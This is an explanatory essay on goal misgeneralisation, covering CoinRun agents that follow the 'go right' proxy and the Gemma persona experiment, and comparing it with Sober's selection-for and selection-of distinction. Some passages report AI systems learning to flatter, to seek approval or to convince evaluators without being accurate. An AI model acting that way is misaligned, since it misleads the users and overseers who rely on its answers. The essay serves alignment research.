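# Which objective gradient-based training selects when the true objective and a proxy covary

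## A true objective, a proxy, and training data on which they agree

Machine-learning engineers gather examples or build a practice environment, choose a way of scoring performance, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the system until it scores well. The *true objective*, or intended objective, is what they want the system to pursue. Often the system could score just as well by following a *proxy*, a different objective or feature that agrees with the true one on most or all training cases. The two then *covary*, meaning they rise and fall together in the training data. A system that has learned the proxy looks faultless until it meets a situation where the proxy and the true objective disagree, and there it may skilfully follow the proxy instead.

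The usual example is CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Collecting the coin brings the only reward, and a program can generate any number of levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues adapted a later version of the game, from *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), with a reward of 10 for the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

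### Loss, gradient descent, reward and policy

A *loss* is a single number for how badly a system is doing on its training cases. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the sorting of dog and cat pictures. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, and the network has to turn that list into 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. Its output f(x; θ) depends on the picture x and on a long list of adjustable numbers θ, the parameters. With correct labels y₁, …, y_K, one common loss is

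J(θ) = ½ Σₖ (yₖ − f(xₖ; θ))²

The sum covers only the training pictures. A network could bring it to zero by memorising them, so engineers hold back other pictures for testing.

*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. Hanada compares it to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. Each step changes every parameter θᵢ to θᵢ − ε ∂J/∂θᵢ, where J is the loss and ε is the learning rate. For small ε, the loss falls by roughly ε times the squared length of the gradient, so it keeps falling until the gradient is close to zero. This may happen at a local minimum rather than the lowest one. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of cases. Hanada's example of a bad stopping point involves a proxy. If several training pictures show huskies in snow, the network may settle on "snow means dog", although a batch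 without those pictures can move it away from that rule.

Often there is no list of correct answers to train on, only the results of the system's actions. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts in an environment and receives a *reward*, a number that depends on the situation, the action and what follows. Training aims to raise the expected *return*, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 per time step, so a coin with a reward of 10 adds about 9.05 to the return if it is reached at step 100. The training algorithm changes the parameters to make actions that turned out well more probable. In CoinRun, the network's input is the picture on the screen, and the reward affects the network only through these parameter changes.

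A *policy* is the rule a system uses to turn observations into actions. In CoinRun, the policy takes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and outputs one of seven actions (*Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The parameters determine the policy for every possible image, including images of levels that never appeared in training.

### Why the data cannot rank the two

Take two policies, π₁ and π₂, that give the same probabilities to the same actions in every state that either can reach during training. Start both in the same training level. Their first actions have the same distribution, hence so do the states that follow, hence so do the second actions, and so on to the end of the episode. Every course of play is equally likely under both. Write V(π; Λ) for the expected return of policy π over a distribution of levels Λ. Then

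V(π₁; Λ_train) = V(π₂; Λ_train)

whatever the reward function is, so long as it depends only on states and actions. The supervised case is simpler still: if two settings of θ give the same output on every training picture, every term of J is equal and so is the sum. More data of the same kind will not help. A penalty on large parameters could still separate the two networks, but the engineers add that penalty to the loss themselves. It is not information about the task.

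In CoinRun, policies can earn the same return without acting identically. One agent may jump at the coin and another may walk into it, and their returns are equal if both reach it at the same step. If the agent that simply runs right is slightly faster, its discounted return is higher. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) accordingly uses a weaker condition, requiring only that two parameter settings both do well in training and behave differently afterwards. They write that which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and on *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution to another that fits the data equally well.

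They also work through a case small enough to check by hand. A traveller, Alice, has chosen flights twice, and an assistant searches for weights on price, number of stops and night travel that reproduce her choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3: she likes cheap flights, hates stops and dislikes flying at night. The assistant happens to find 1, −5 and 2. Adding up the weighted features gives these scores:

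| Option | Alice's true weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: price 7, non-stop, night (Alice took this) | −10 | 9 |
| First choice: price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First choice: price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second choice: price 8, non-stop, night (Alice took this) | −11 | 10 |
| Second choice: price 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second choice: price 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

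Both sets of weights pick the flight Alice chose both times. Her aversion to stops is enough to explain every choice in the record, so the record doesn't even show whether the other two weights are positive or negative. If the assistant is offered two non-stop flights, a cheap one during the day and an expensive one at night, it books the one she would like less.

Even when two policies earn the same training reward, gradient ascent can favour the one that starts with more weight. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised learner that is a weighted mixture of fixed policies and adjusts only the weights. Let wᵢ be the weight of policy i, rᵢ its expected training reward and r̄ the current average over the mixture. If wᵢ is proportional to exp(ηᵢ), gradient ascent on the expected reward changes ηᵢ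 at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). For two policies that share the best reward r*, the gap between their η values changes at the rate (w₁ − w₂)(r* − r̄). The policy with the larger starting weight therefore extends its lead as long as worse policies keep the average below r*. Training a real network also changes the policies themselves, so this analysis illustrates one mechanism rather than a general law.

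To build a language model that matched the sketch, the same researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two personas. "Alice" answers correctly if the question is labelled A and refuses if it is labelled B; "Bob" does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on only A-labelled questions then raised the probability of the Alice persona to 1. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 with label A and fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions with label B. A persona that answered correctly under both labels would have received the same reward as Alice in that training, but the fine-tuning had not supplied one.

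### Perfect and imperfect covariation

A *distinguishing case* is a situation in which pursuing the proxy gives a worse result by the true objective, such as a CoinRun level with the coin on a ledge that an agent running right would miss. A situation in which pursuing the true objective gives a worse result by the proxy does not count on its own, because the definition concerns only whether training ever penalises the proxy. Covariation is *perfect* if the training data contain no distinguishing cases and *imperfect* if they contain a few.

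Suppose that in one training level in a hundred, running right does not reach the coin. Ignoring the discount, a policy that reaches every coin collects 1,000 over a hundred levels, and a policy that only runs right collects 990. The first policy earns a higher return on the training data, but only by one per cent. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) model training as a process that may stop anywhere within some distance ε of the best possible return. With returns on a scale from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can lie within that distance whenever the share of levels that distinguish the two objectives is at most ε. This result shows that training can end at the proxy, but not how probable that is, because they deliberately leave out inductive bias.

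### A wrong reward and a right reward wrongly generalised

Designers can get an unwanted objective in two ways. In *misspecification*, the reward is wrong because it favours something they did not want. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct, but the system competently pursues an unintended objective in new situations. Langosco and colleagues tell the two apart by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. An agent that runs past a coin in mid-level scores 0 under the rule "10 for the coin", so it has misgeneralised. If the designers had wanted coins but written "10 for touching the right-hand wall", the same run would score 10 and the reward would be misspecified. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better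 at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making their answers more accurate.

On the training levels, every coin is beside the wall and the two rules give the same rewards, so the designers cannot tell from those rewards whether their rule is wrong or the agent has misgeneralised. They need to know what reward the rule would give in a level nobody has played yet, which can be hard to establish when the rule is a human judgement. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. The model may have misgeneralised, if the fine-tuning data contained few harmful questions and "give an informative answer" fitted the rest. But the people rating answers were instructed to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such advice when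 they saw it, in which case the feedback was wrong and the model did not misgeneralise. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations.

### What "pursue" means, and who decides which is the proxy

Here, saying that a trained system pursues an objective is a claim about how it behaves under a *distribution shift*, when the situations it meets in use differ from those in training. Langosco and colleagues call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to pursue its *behavioural objective*. To distinguish pursuing such an objective from mere breakdown, they ask whether a recorded path is better explained by a goal-directed agent or by a "device", a fixed rule with no goal behind it. They tested this method on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 to goal-directedness for paths to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 for paths that mostly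 wandered at random. The calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments, so for CoinRun the judgement rests on watching what the agent does.

Shah and colleagues count a system as pursuing a goal if its behaviour performs the task well in the given setting, even if it has no internal representation of the goal and no desire to reach it. They add that the system must also be capable of the intended task in that setting; otherwise, the failure is one of capability. Under this definition, several objectives can fit the same behaviour. A run to the end of a CoinRun level fits "move right" and "go to the wall" equally well, and telling them apart takes another kind of level. A network would count as pursuing "go right" whether it represents a target and searches for ways to reach it or only has reflexes that move the character right past obstacles.

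The training data also don't determine which of the two objectives is the true one. A second team might want an agent that can reach the far end of any level. They could reward it for touching the end wall and train it on the same levels, with the coins still in place, and it would receive the same rewards. For them, "reach the coin" would be the proxy, and an agent that turned aside for a coin halfway along would have misgeneralised. Langosco and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in a maze game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem, which is an error only if they meant it to collect lines rather than yellow things.

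## Selection for a trait and selection of a trait

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. The distinction applies when two properties always occur together but only one of them affects the outcome. For example, a heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals that inherited one effect inherited the other, but hearts spread because they pump. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* pumping but only selection *of* thumping.

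### Sober's toy and his two definitions

Sober illustrated the distinction with a child's toy. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes the toy as a cylinder with three levels separated by two perforated layers, the upper of which has larger holes. A child puts small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls in at the top and shakes the toy. The red balls end up at the bottom, the blue ones in the middle and the yellow ones at the top. All the balls at the bottom are small and red, so there has been selection of small balls and selection of red balls. But there has been selection only for smallness, because the balls' size let them through the holes. A small green ball would also have fallen to the bottom, while a large red one would have stayed at the top.

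In a later paper, Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, gives the definitions for organisms:

- There is selection *of* trait T if individuals with T have a higher average fitness than individuals without it.
- There is selection *for* trait T if having T causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than having the alternatives present in the population.

Only the second definition refers to causes, and this affects which traits can be substituted for one another in a claim about selection. Write W(T) for the average fitness of the individuals with T and W(not-T) for the average fitness of the rest. There is selection of T if W(T) − W(not-T) is positive. This difference depends only on which individuals have the trait, so it is the same for any trait U that exactly the same individuals have. Philosophers call such traits *coextensive*, and they call "selection of"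 *transparent* because replacing one coextensive trait with another never changes whether the claim is true.

"Selection for" is *opaque*. In the toy, "there was selection for smallness" is true and "there was selection for redness" is false, although the small balls are the red balls. Sober traces the opacity to the causal phrase in the definition, "having T causes". The sentence "the ball's being small made it fall" stays true if you describe the ball as the first one in or the one with a scratch, but becomes false if you replace "being small" with "being red".

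The redness of the balls is a case of selection of a property without selection for it, but the reverse can also happen. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* discusses an example from Sober's book in which a population has two types. Type A is more vulnerable to disease and type B to predators, and the losses balance exactly, so the types are equally fit and neither becomes more common. There is still selection for resistance to disease and for resistance to predators, but no selection of either type.

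### Fodor's challenge

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought that this opacity was fatal to Darwin's theory. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, recalls that he began with a complaint about evolutionary psychology and came to see a deeper tension between Darwinism and "intensional" theories, meaning theories that contain opaque claims. Sober reconstructs the argument, which has roughly these steps:

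1. To explain why organisms have the traits they have, the theory of natural selection must claim that there was selection for some of those traits.
2. Such claims are opaque. If two traits are coextensive, something must make it true that selection was for one and not for the other.
3. Only two things could do that: a mind that chose with one of the traits in view, or laws about the relative fitness of having the traits.
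4. Nature has no mind, and there are no such laws.
5. So natural selection cannot explain the distribution of traits.

The options in step 3 are less arbitrary than they look, because each would determine which of two traits that occur together is selected for. If a pigeon breeder wants broad tails, she is selecting for broad tails even if every broad-tailed bird in her loft is also white. A law would also distinguish the two traits, because it would cover cases that never arose, such as a broad-tailed brown bird.

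Fodor argues against laws of selection on the grounds that no generalization about which traits are fitter seems to hold. Neither being big nor being small is fitter, other things being equal, since the world is full of creatures of both kinds. He compares selection to getting rich. People have become rich through inheritance, luck, friends in high places and highway robbery, but each works only in the right circumstances, so he doubts that there could be a theory of getting rich as such.

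### Sober's reply

If Fodor's argument worked, no claim that "having this trait caused better survival" would be true of any population. Biologists believe they have excellent evidence for many such claims, such as that agricultural pests underwent selection for resistance to the insecticide DDT. Sober concludes that one of the premises is false, and he rejects step 3. In Fodor's retelling of the toy, the balls are marbles, the round ones are red, and only round marbles pass through the round holes. Fodor had agreed that the toy selects for roundness and not for redness, and he explained this by the structure of the mechanism. But a mechanism is neither a mind nor a law about fitness, so his own account allows a third option. Mechanisms also exist in nature, and if the shape of a hole can make it true that there was selection for roundness, the chemistry of an insecticide can make it true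 that there was selection for resistance.

Sober also thinks there are laws of the kind Fodor wanted. "Big is fitter than small" fails as a law because it leaves out the environment. His example of a better one comes from R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Suppose a population has M males and F females, and the next generation will have N members. Each member has one father and one mother, so males will average N/M offspring and females N/F. If females outnumber males, N/M is larger, and parents who have more sons can expect more grandchildren. Hence, if mating is random and sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, there will be selection for producing equal numbers and against producing mostly daughters. This generalisation does not refer to any particular species, place or date, and it also applies to populations that have never existed.

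Fodor could grant this and still object that the sex ratio has nothing to do with, say, camouflage. Sober agrees that cases of selection have little in common, but he denies that a theory needs a condition they all share. He compares the theory of selection with classical physics, in which gravity and electricity arise in different ways and each has its own *source law*, but the same *consequence laws*, such as F = ma, describe what any force does. In biology, Fisher's model is a source law, and the same consequence laws describe how selection of any origin changes a population.

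He also disputes step 1, because claims about selection *of* a trait can explain something on their own. Suppose individuals meet in pairs, and each altruist loses c units of fitness to give its partner b units. Let r be the probability that an altruist's partner is an altruist minus the probability that a selfish individual's partner is an altruist. Altruists receive help more often by r, so their average fitness exceeds that of selfish individuals by br − c, and they will probably become more common if r > c/b. Comparing average fitnesses explains why altruists spread, although saying what there was selection *for* gives a fuller account of the causes.

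Sober's reply convincingly explains what makes such claims true. To find out which ones are true, biologists study cases in which the traits vary separately. Jeler describes a laboratory study by Candolin (2004) of the water boatman *Sigara falleni*, an insect whose males have a claw-like segment, the pala, on each front leg. Larger males tend to have larger palae. When females chose mates, males with large bodies and males with large palae both did better, but with the other trait held fixed, only pala size had a significant effect. So female choice produced selection for large palae and only selection of large bodies. When males competed directly with each other, large bodies helped and large palae hindered. Because males with large palae also tended to have large bodies, the two effects roughly cancelled out for them.

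The statistics behind this are simple for two traits measured on a common scale. Let β₁ and β₂ be the effects of each trait on reproductive success with the other held fixed, and let r now be the correlation between the traits. The observed association between the first trait and success is then

s₁ = β₁ + rβ₂

and for the second trait it is s₂ = β₂ + rβ₁. As long as r lies strictly between −1 and 1, one can solve these two equations for β₁ and β₂. If r = 1, both associations equal β₁ + β₂, and observation alone cannot divide the sum. An experimenter would have to alter one of the traits directly. The toy is a case of this sort, since colour and size match perfectly in the batch, and yet there is a definite answer to which of them moved the balls.

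### What the frog's eye detects

In the toy example, only one of the two properties affects what is selected. The distinction is harder to apply when several properties help explain why a trait spread, as in a much-discussed case from the philosophy of mind.

*Teleological theories* of the mind try to explain in biological terms how a brain state can be about something. In the version that Artiga sets out, a state represents flies if the mechanism behind it has the function of producing that state when a fly is present. It has that function if there was selection for the mechanism because it produced the state in those conditions. Such theories are attractive partly because they can explain how a state could be mistaken. A detector that responds to the wrong thing still has the function of responding to the right one, just as a heart that stops still has the function of pumping.

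The leopard frog, *Rana pipiens*, shoots out its tongue whenever something small and dark moves past at a suitable distance and speed. In the places where frogs evolved, these things were often flies, and the frogs got a meal. Frogs also snap at pellets. (Real frogs eat more than flies, but the literature usually ignores this.) Some state in the frog's brain links the sight to the snap, and philosophers disagree about whether it represents a fly, food or just a small dark moving thing. The answer determines when the frog has made a mistake:

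| If the state represents… | A passing pellet | An edible beetle | A poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| a small dark moving thing | correct | correct | correct |
| a fly | mistake | mistake | correct |
| food | mistake | correct | mistake |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two problems. Fodor raised the first in 1990 by supposing that, in the frog's surroundings, all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. Snapping at flies then helped ancestral frogs exactly as much as snapping at small dark moving things, so the frogs' evolutionary history seems to fit either description of their detector's function.

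The second problem arises even when the overlap is imperfect. Karen Neander, a philosopher who has herself defended a teleological theory, illustrated it with a population of antelopes in which an altered form of haemoglobin spread. It increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground with richer pasture, where they ate better and had more young. Each of these effects helped the alteration to spread, so there was selection for all of them. The frog's detector likewise spread both because it responded to dark moving things and because this brought in food. Sober's distinction excludes properties that made no causal contribution, such as the redness of the balls, but it doesn't single out one cause in a chain where each contributed.

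### The target of selection argument

Many defenders of teleological theories have nevertheless tried to pick out one content using counterfactuals like those for the toy. Goode and Griffiths (1995), in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, named this the *target of selection argument*. As Artiga sets it out, if dark specks had come with pellets instead of flies, frogs would not have evolved this detector. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. The connection with flies survives a change in how flies look, but the connection with dark specks does not survive the absence of flies, so the state represents flies.

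Ruth Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro concluded that the state represents food, because if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved a way of detecting whatever was food. Goode and Griffiths extended this reasoning to an absurd result. If food had not improved fitness, frogs would have evolved a way of detecting whatever did, so the state represents "fitness-enhancing thing", as does every other representation that natural selection has produced.

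They illustrate the argument's mistake with the polar bear's coat, which is thick and therefore both warm and heavy. Sober's test correctly shows that there was selection for warmth, because a heavy coat that was not warm would not have spread, but a warm coat that was not heavy would have. They think the mistake is to apply the same test to "warm" and "fitness-enhancing" as if these properties competed, when warmth is how the coat enhances fitness. A warm coat that did not enhance fitness would not have spread, and a fitness-enhancing coat that was not warm would have, so the test would wrongly imply that there was no selection for warmth. Similarly, a toy that admits only red balls selects for both redness and colour. They therefore allow the frog's state to have several contents. A population geneticist can say that it represents fitness-enhancing things, an ecologist flies, and a neuroanatomist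 moving dark dots.

Artiga thinks that both sides misuse Sober. Against Goode and Griffiths, he points out that nothing can be red without having a colour, so one cannot ask what would have happened to a ball that was red and colourless. But a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, in a hot country for example, and a fly can fail to be food. The properties in each of these pairs are distinct, so a difference of level does not explain why the test fails. He also objects that if what a frog's state represents depends on the interests of the scientist describing it, the theory has abandoned its aim of explaining representation without presupposing minds.

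He objects that the target of selection argument changes two things at once. Sober's test is to keep the toy and the result fixed, alter one property of a ball, and see whether the ball still ends up at the bottom. In the frog's case, altering the property also alters the result. Frogs with this detector would have starved if flies had not been dark moving things, and also if dark moving things had not been food. Defenders of the argument can get different answers in the two cases only by imagining frogs with a different detector, and then they are no longer asking what caused the detector that frogs actually have.

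Artiga adds that this kind of counterfactual depends on irrelevant facts. If flies had lacked X, the proteins that make them nourishing, frogs might have evolved to hunt another animal that contained X. But if all such animals were poisonous or too fast, it might have been easier for frogs to keep eating flies and adapt to the proteins flies did have. On the target of selection argument, whether today's frogs represent flies or X would depend on how hard it is to catch animals they have never hunted.

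These objections seem decisive against the argument as its defenders use it, although Artiga goes too far in treating every candidate as equally a cause. If beetles of the same size, colour, movement and food value had taken the place of flies throughout the frogs' history, the same detector would presumably have spread. This is a proper use of Sober's test, with the result held fixed, and it suggests that being a fly had no effect of its own on the detector's spread. The test can't decide between the prey's look and its food value, because the detector would not have spread if either had been missing. This result fits Nicholas Agar's proposal, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the state represents small, dark, moving frog food.

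### The case for accepting indeterminacy

Neander and Millikan each argue about what the frog's visual state represents without relying on the disputed counterfactuals, but they reach different conclusions. Neander considers what triggers the state. A frog's visual system does not respond to nutritional value, and there cannot have been selection for a sensitivity it never had, so she concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. Millikan considers the mechanism that uses the state to aim the tongue. That mechanism fed ancestral frogs only when the state coincided with food, so she concludes that the state represents food.

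Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to test Millikan's answer. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things set off. Those kimu enjoy the state, and climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red of the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents an absence of snorf. Pietroski finds this implausible, since a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the consequence, and replies that what an animal represents need not be what sets off the representation, since a tortoise can recognise food although nutritional value is invisible.

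Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, thinks there may be no single right answer about what a frog's signal represents. He orders the candidates from low to high. The frog tracks small dark moving things *in order to* track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. "Low" contents describe what triggers the signal, and "high" contents describe what made responding to it worthwhile. Suppose that ninety of every hundred things a frog snaps at are edible. On the low reading all hundred signals are true. On the high reading only ninety are, but each true signal is more valuable because it brings a meal.

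Theories that base a signal's content on either the conditions for past success or the signal's immediate causes have trouble excluding implausible contents. Neander described a male hoverfly that chases females. If the content of his signal includes everything that past success required, it must include the female's being fertile and living long enough to lay eggs, so he is mistaken whenever he chases a female that a bat is about to eat. Neander's own theory favours immediate causes and risks the opposite problem, since the pattern of light on a frog's retina is an even more immediate cause of the frog's signal than the moving object is. She added a condition to exclude such contents, but several critics doubt that it works.

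Bergman's positive argument starts from the disagreement among philosophers in this debate. They hold rival theories and also disagree about what content a good theory should assign to the frog's state, and appeals to intuition only repeat the disagreement. But nobody proposes that the frog represents pellets or distant helicopters. The serious candidates all lie on the ladder, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the state has no unique content or, as he prefers to put it, that it has several contents. The low content explains what the frog can and cannot tell apart, and the high content explains why snapping benefits the frog.

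He compares this with vagueness. It may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but "bald" clearly does not apply to a man with a full head of hair, and people communicate well with the word. Bergman admits that the comparison is imperfect, because some of the frog's signals may have no clear cases on which everyone agrees. Disagreement alone is also weak evidence of indeterminacy, since people disagree about plenty of questions that have answers. His better point is that all parties already accept the facts about what triggers the snap and what made it useful, so someone who refuses to call one of these "the content" can explain frogs' behavior just as well.

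This would be hard to accept if it applied to human beliefs, which most philosophers think have definite contents. Bergman argues that it need not, because each belief is connected with so many others. Imagine a frog that learns to ignore dark moving things after hearing the pop of a pellet gun. If its signal represented only small dark moving things, the frog would now be missing some that are really there, and we would have to say it had learned to see worse. It is more natural to say that the frog has become better at recognising food, which rules out the low content. The high content is ruled out because a belief has no single behaviour attached to it. The belief that there is a fly on the wall may lead someone to fetch a newspaper, open a window or do nothing, so its content cannot be the conditions under which any one of those actions succeeds. All these uses of the belief normally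 depend on there being a fly on the wall. Bergman calls the argument impressionistic and records Peter Schulte's objection that the learning frog's signal might have represented its usual triggers all along, and changed its content when the triggers changed.

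## Whether gradient descent selects for one objective over another

In Sober's toy, there was selection for smallness and none for redness, because only size determines what fits through the holes. CoinRun has a similar rule, which gives a reward of 10 when the character touches the coin. But this rule scores runs through a level, whereas training produces a network, and many different networks can produce the same run. The rule alone therefore doesn't show that training selects for coin-seeking, or that an agent which runs past the coin is an accident.

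### Three questions about one agent

Asking whether training selected for the coin may mean asking what the reward causally depended on, which computation inside the network the updates strengthened, or which feature the trained agent follows. Answering each question requires a different experiment.

If the coin is moved elsewhere in a training level and the agent repeats the same moves, its run to the right earns nothing, so the reward depended on touching the coin. The game's program determines this, and it is the same for every network.

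The updates are harder to trace. In the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms, a run with return R changes the parameters by

Δθ = ε R Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the parameters θ. The reward rule enters this formula only through the number R. Which parameters change depends on the network, because a parameter changes only if a small change in it would have altered the probability of the actions taken. An experimenter could test whether the updates reinforce a computation by silencing it, which means holding its output at zero while the agent plays a training level. If the rewarded actions become less probable, the computation was contributing to them and the updates were reinforcing it.

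Langosco and colleagues tested what the trained agent follows by freezing its parameters and then moving the coin. The agent generally ran past the coin.

A small network shows how the three answers can differ. Suppose the agent can only go left or right, and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = aT + cC. T is 1 if the level continues to the right. C is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. On every training level T and C are both 1, so only the sum a + c affects what the agent does, and gradient descent changes a and c by equal amounts. Suppose one network starts with a = 2 and c = 0, another starts with a = 0 and c = 2, and training adds 1 to both a and c in each network. The table gives each trained network's probability of going right.

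| Situation | Right-goer (a = 3, c = 1) | Coin-seeker (a = 1, c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Training level | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Training level, coin computation silenced | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Training level, terrain computation silenced | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Coin moved to the left after training | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Silencing either computation lowers the probability in both networks, so the updates strengthened both computations in each network. But when the coin moves, one network turns back for it, while the right-goer follows the terrain even though its reward depended on the coin.

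The duration of the silencing matters. If the experimenter held the coin computation at zero throughout training, a could grow to 4 by itself and the agent would reach the coins just as often. That would show that training can succeed without the coin computation, but the updates may still have strengthened it when it was available. Artiga's objection to imagining frogs with a different detector also applies here.

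### The tie between coin-seekers and right-goers

Suppose one policy heads for the coin wherever it is, another goes right, and a third wanders about and misses the coin. On the training levels, the first two always score the same and the third scores nothing. In Sober's causal sense, there is selection for coin-seeking over wandering, and also for going right over wandering. Unlike the redness of the balls, the proxy of going right is a real cause of the reward in these levels, because it takes the character to the coin.

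Training therefore selects for reaching the coin over missing it. But the coin-seeker and the right-goer earn the same reward, so training does not select for either over the other. If training still ends with one of them, something besides reward determined which, such as the starting values of the parameters, the way gradient descent divides credit between features, or a bias toward simple functions.

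Equal scores can hide selection when each type has an advantage that cancels out the other's, as in Sober's example of disease and predators. A coin-seeker and a right-goer that make the same moves on every training level have no such advantages, so their equal scores don't hide selection for coin-seeking. If the coin-seeker instead reached a few coins that the right-goer missed but took longer on the other levels, there would be selection for reliability and for speed, even if the total scores were equal.

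The tie also has to hold in every situation the agent meets during training, including unusual ones caused by random moves. If an agent that always goes right can jump over the coin and get stuck against the wall, an agent that turns back for the coin will earn more reward. An exact tie is an idealisation, and designers who rely on it or worry about it need to check which situations their agent encountered.

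In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the same reasoning to language models. They write that the training data do not clearly distinguish doing what is helpful from doing what makes people say the model is helpful, and that current models have in practice learned to seek approval.

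Their example is only partly a tie, though, because they also note that training often reinforced flattery. If people rated a flattering answer above a more useful one, the data distinguished the two targets, and the reward favoured approval. A model that flatters its users may have learned exactly what the ratings rewarded. The tie argument applies to the remaining cases, where the raters were right about what helped them.

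### One network and no competitors

Selection normally acts on variants, some of which leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent computes changes to a single network rather than eliminating competing variants. Since Sober's definition refers to the alternatives present in a population, one could object that training does not select for anything.

A population turns out not to be essential. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that mutates one network at random and keeps or rejects the result:

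1. Start with parameters x and calculate the loss U(x).
2. Add to each parameter an independent random number from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ².
3. If the loss has not risen, keep the mutant. If it has risen by ΔU, keep the mutant with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise go back to the old network. A larger β makes the rule stricter.
4. Repeat from step 2.

For every possible mutation, the opposite one is equally likely. If the mutations are small and one of such a pair raises the loss by ΔU, the other lowers it by about as much. The procedure always accepts the downhill mutation and accepts the uphill one with a probability of about 1 − βΔU. This slight shortage of uphill moves gives an average change per step of

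−(βσ²/2) ∇U

which is a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. For instance, with one parameter, a slope of 2, σ = 0.01 and β = 10, the average step is 0.001 downhill, while a typical mutation is ten times larger. The network staggers about, and its path matches gradient descent only after averaging over many independent runs. If β is infinite, so that no mutation that raises the loss survives, the average step still points straight downhill but its length no longer depends on the slope.

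The result is exact only in the limit of infinitely small mutations, but Whitelam and colleagues also observed it in simulations of shallow and deep networks with finite mutations. It assumes that the loss is a fixed function of the parameters. Schemes with populations of communicating networks or mutations that rewire them do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Real evolution differs even more from gradient descent, because an organism's fitness depends on what other organisms are doing, and sexual reproduction mixes their genes.

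In this procedure, each mutant competes with its parent. In gradient descent, the competitors are hypothetical, because a derivative gives how much the loss would change if a parameter were slightly different. It seems reasonable to extend Sober's definition to these hypothetical networks, but their parameters are all close to those of the current network. A fully trained network that seeks the coin and one that goes right may have very different parameters, in which case gradient descent never compares them.

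The two methods also treat ties in training loss differently, as the miniature network shows. A mutation that lowers a by 0.1 and raises c by 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so the mutation procedure always accepts both it and its reverse. Given enough steps, the network can drift from going right to seeking the coin and back. Gradient descent, by contrast, keeps the difference between a and c at its initial value. Training on random batches doesn't alter this, because T and C agree on every level in every batch. The averages over many runs still match, but a designer who trains only one network can get different results from the two methods.

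### The same reward with a different metric

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes a broader comparison. He starts from an equation that biologists use to divide the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is the value of a trait, θ̄ is its average, and w is relative fitness, scaled to average 1. The covariance term is the change in θ̄ because fitter types become more common. The other term is the change in θ̄ because the types themselves change, for example by mutation.

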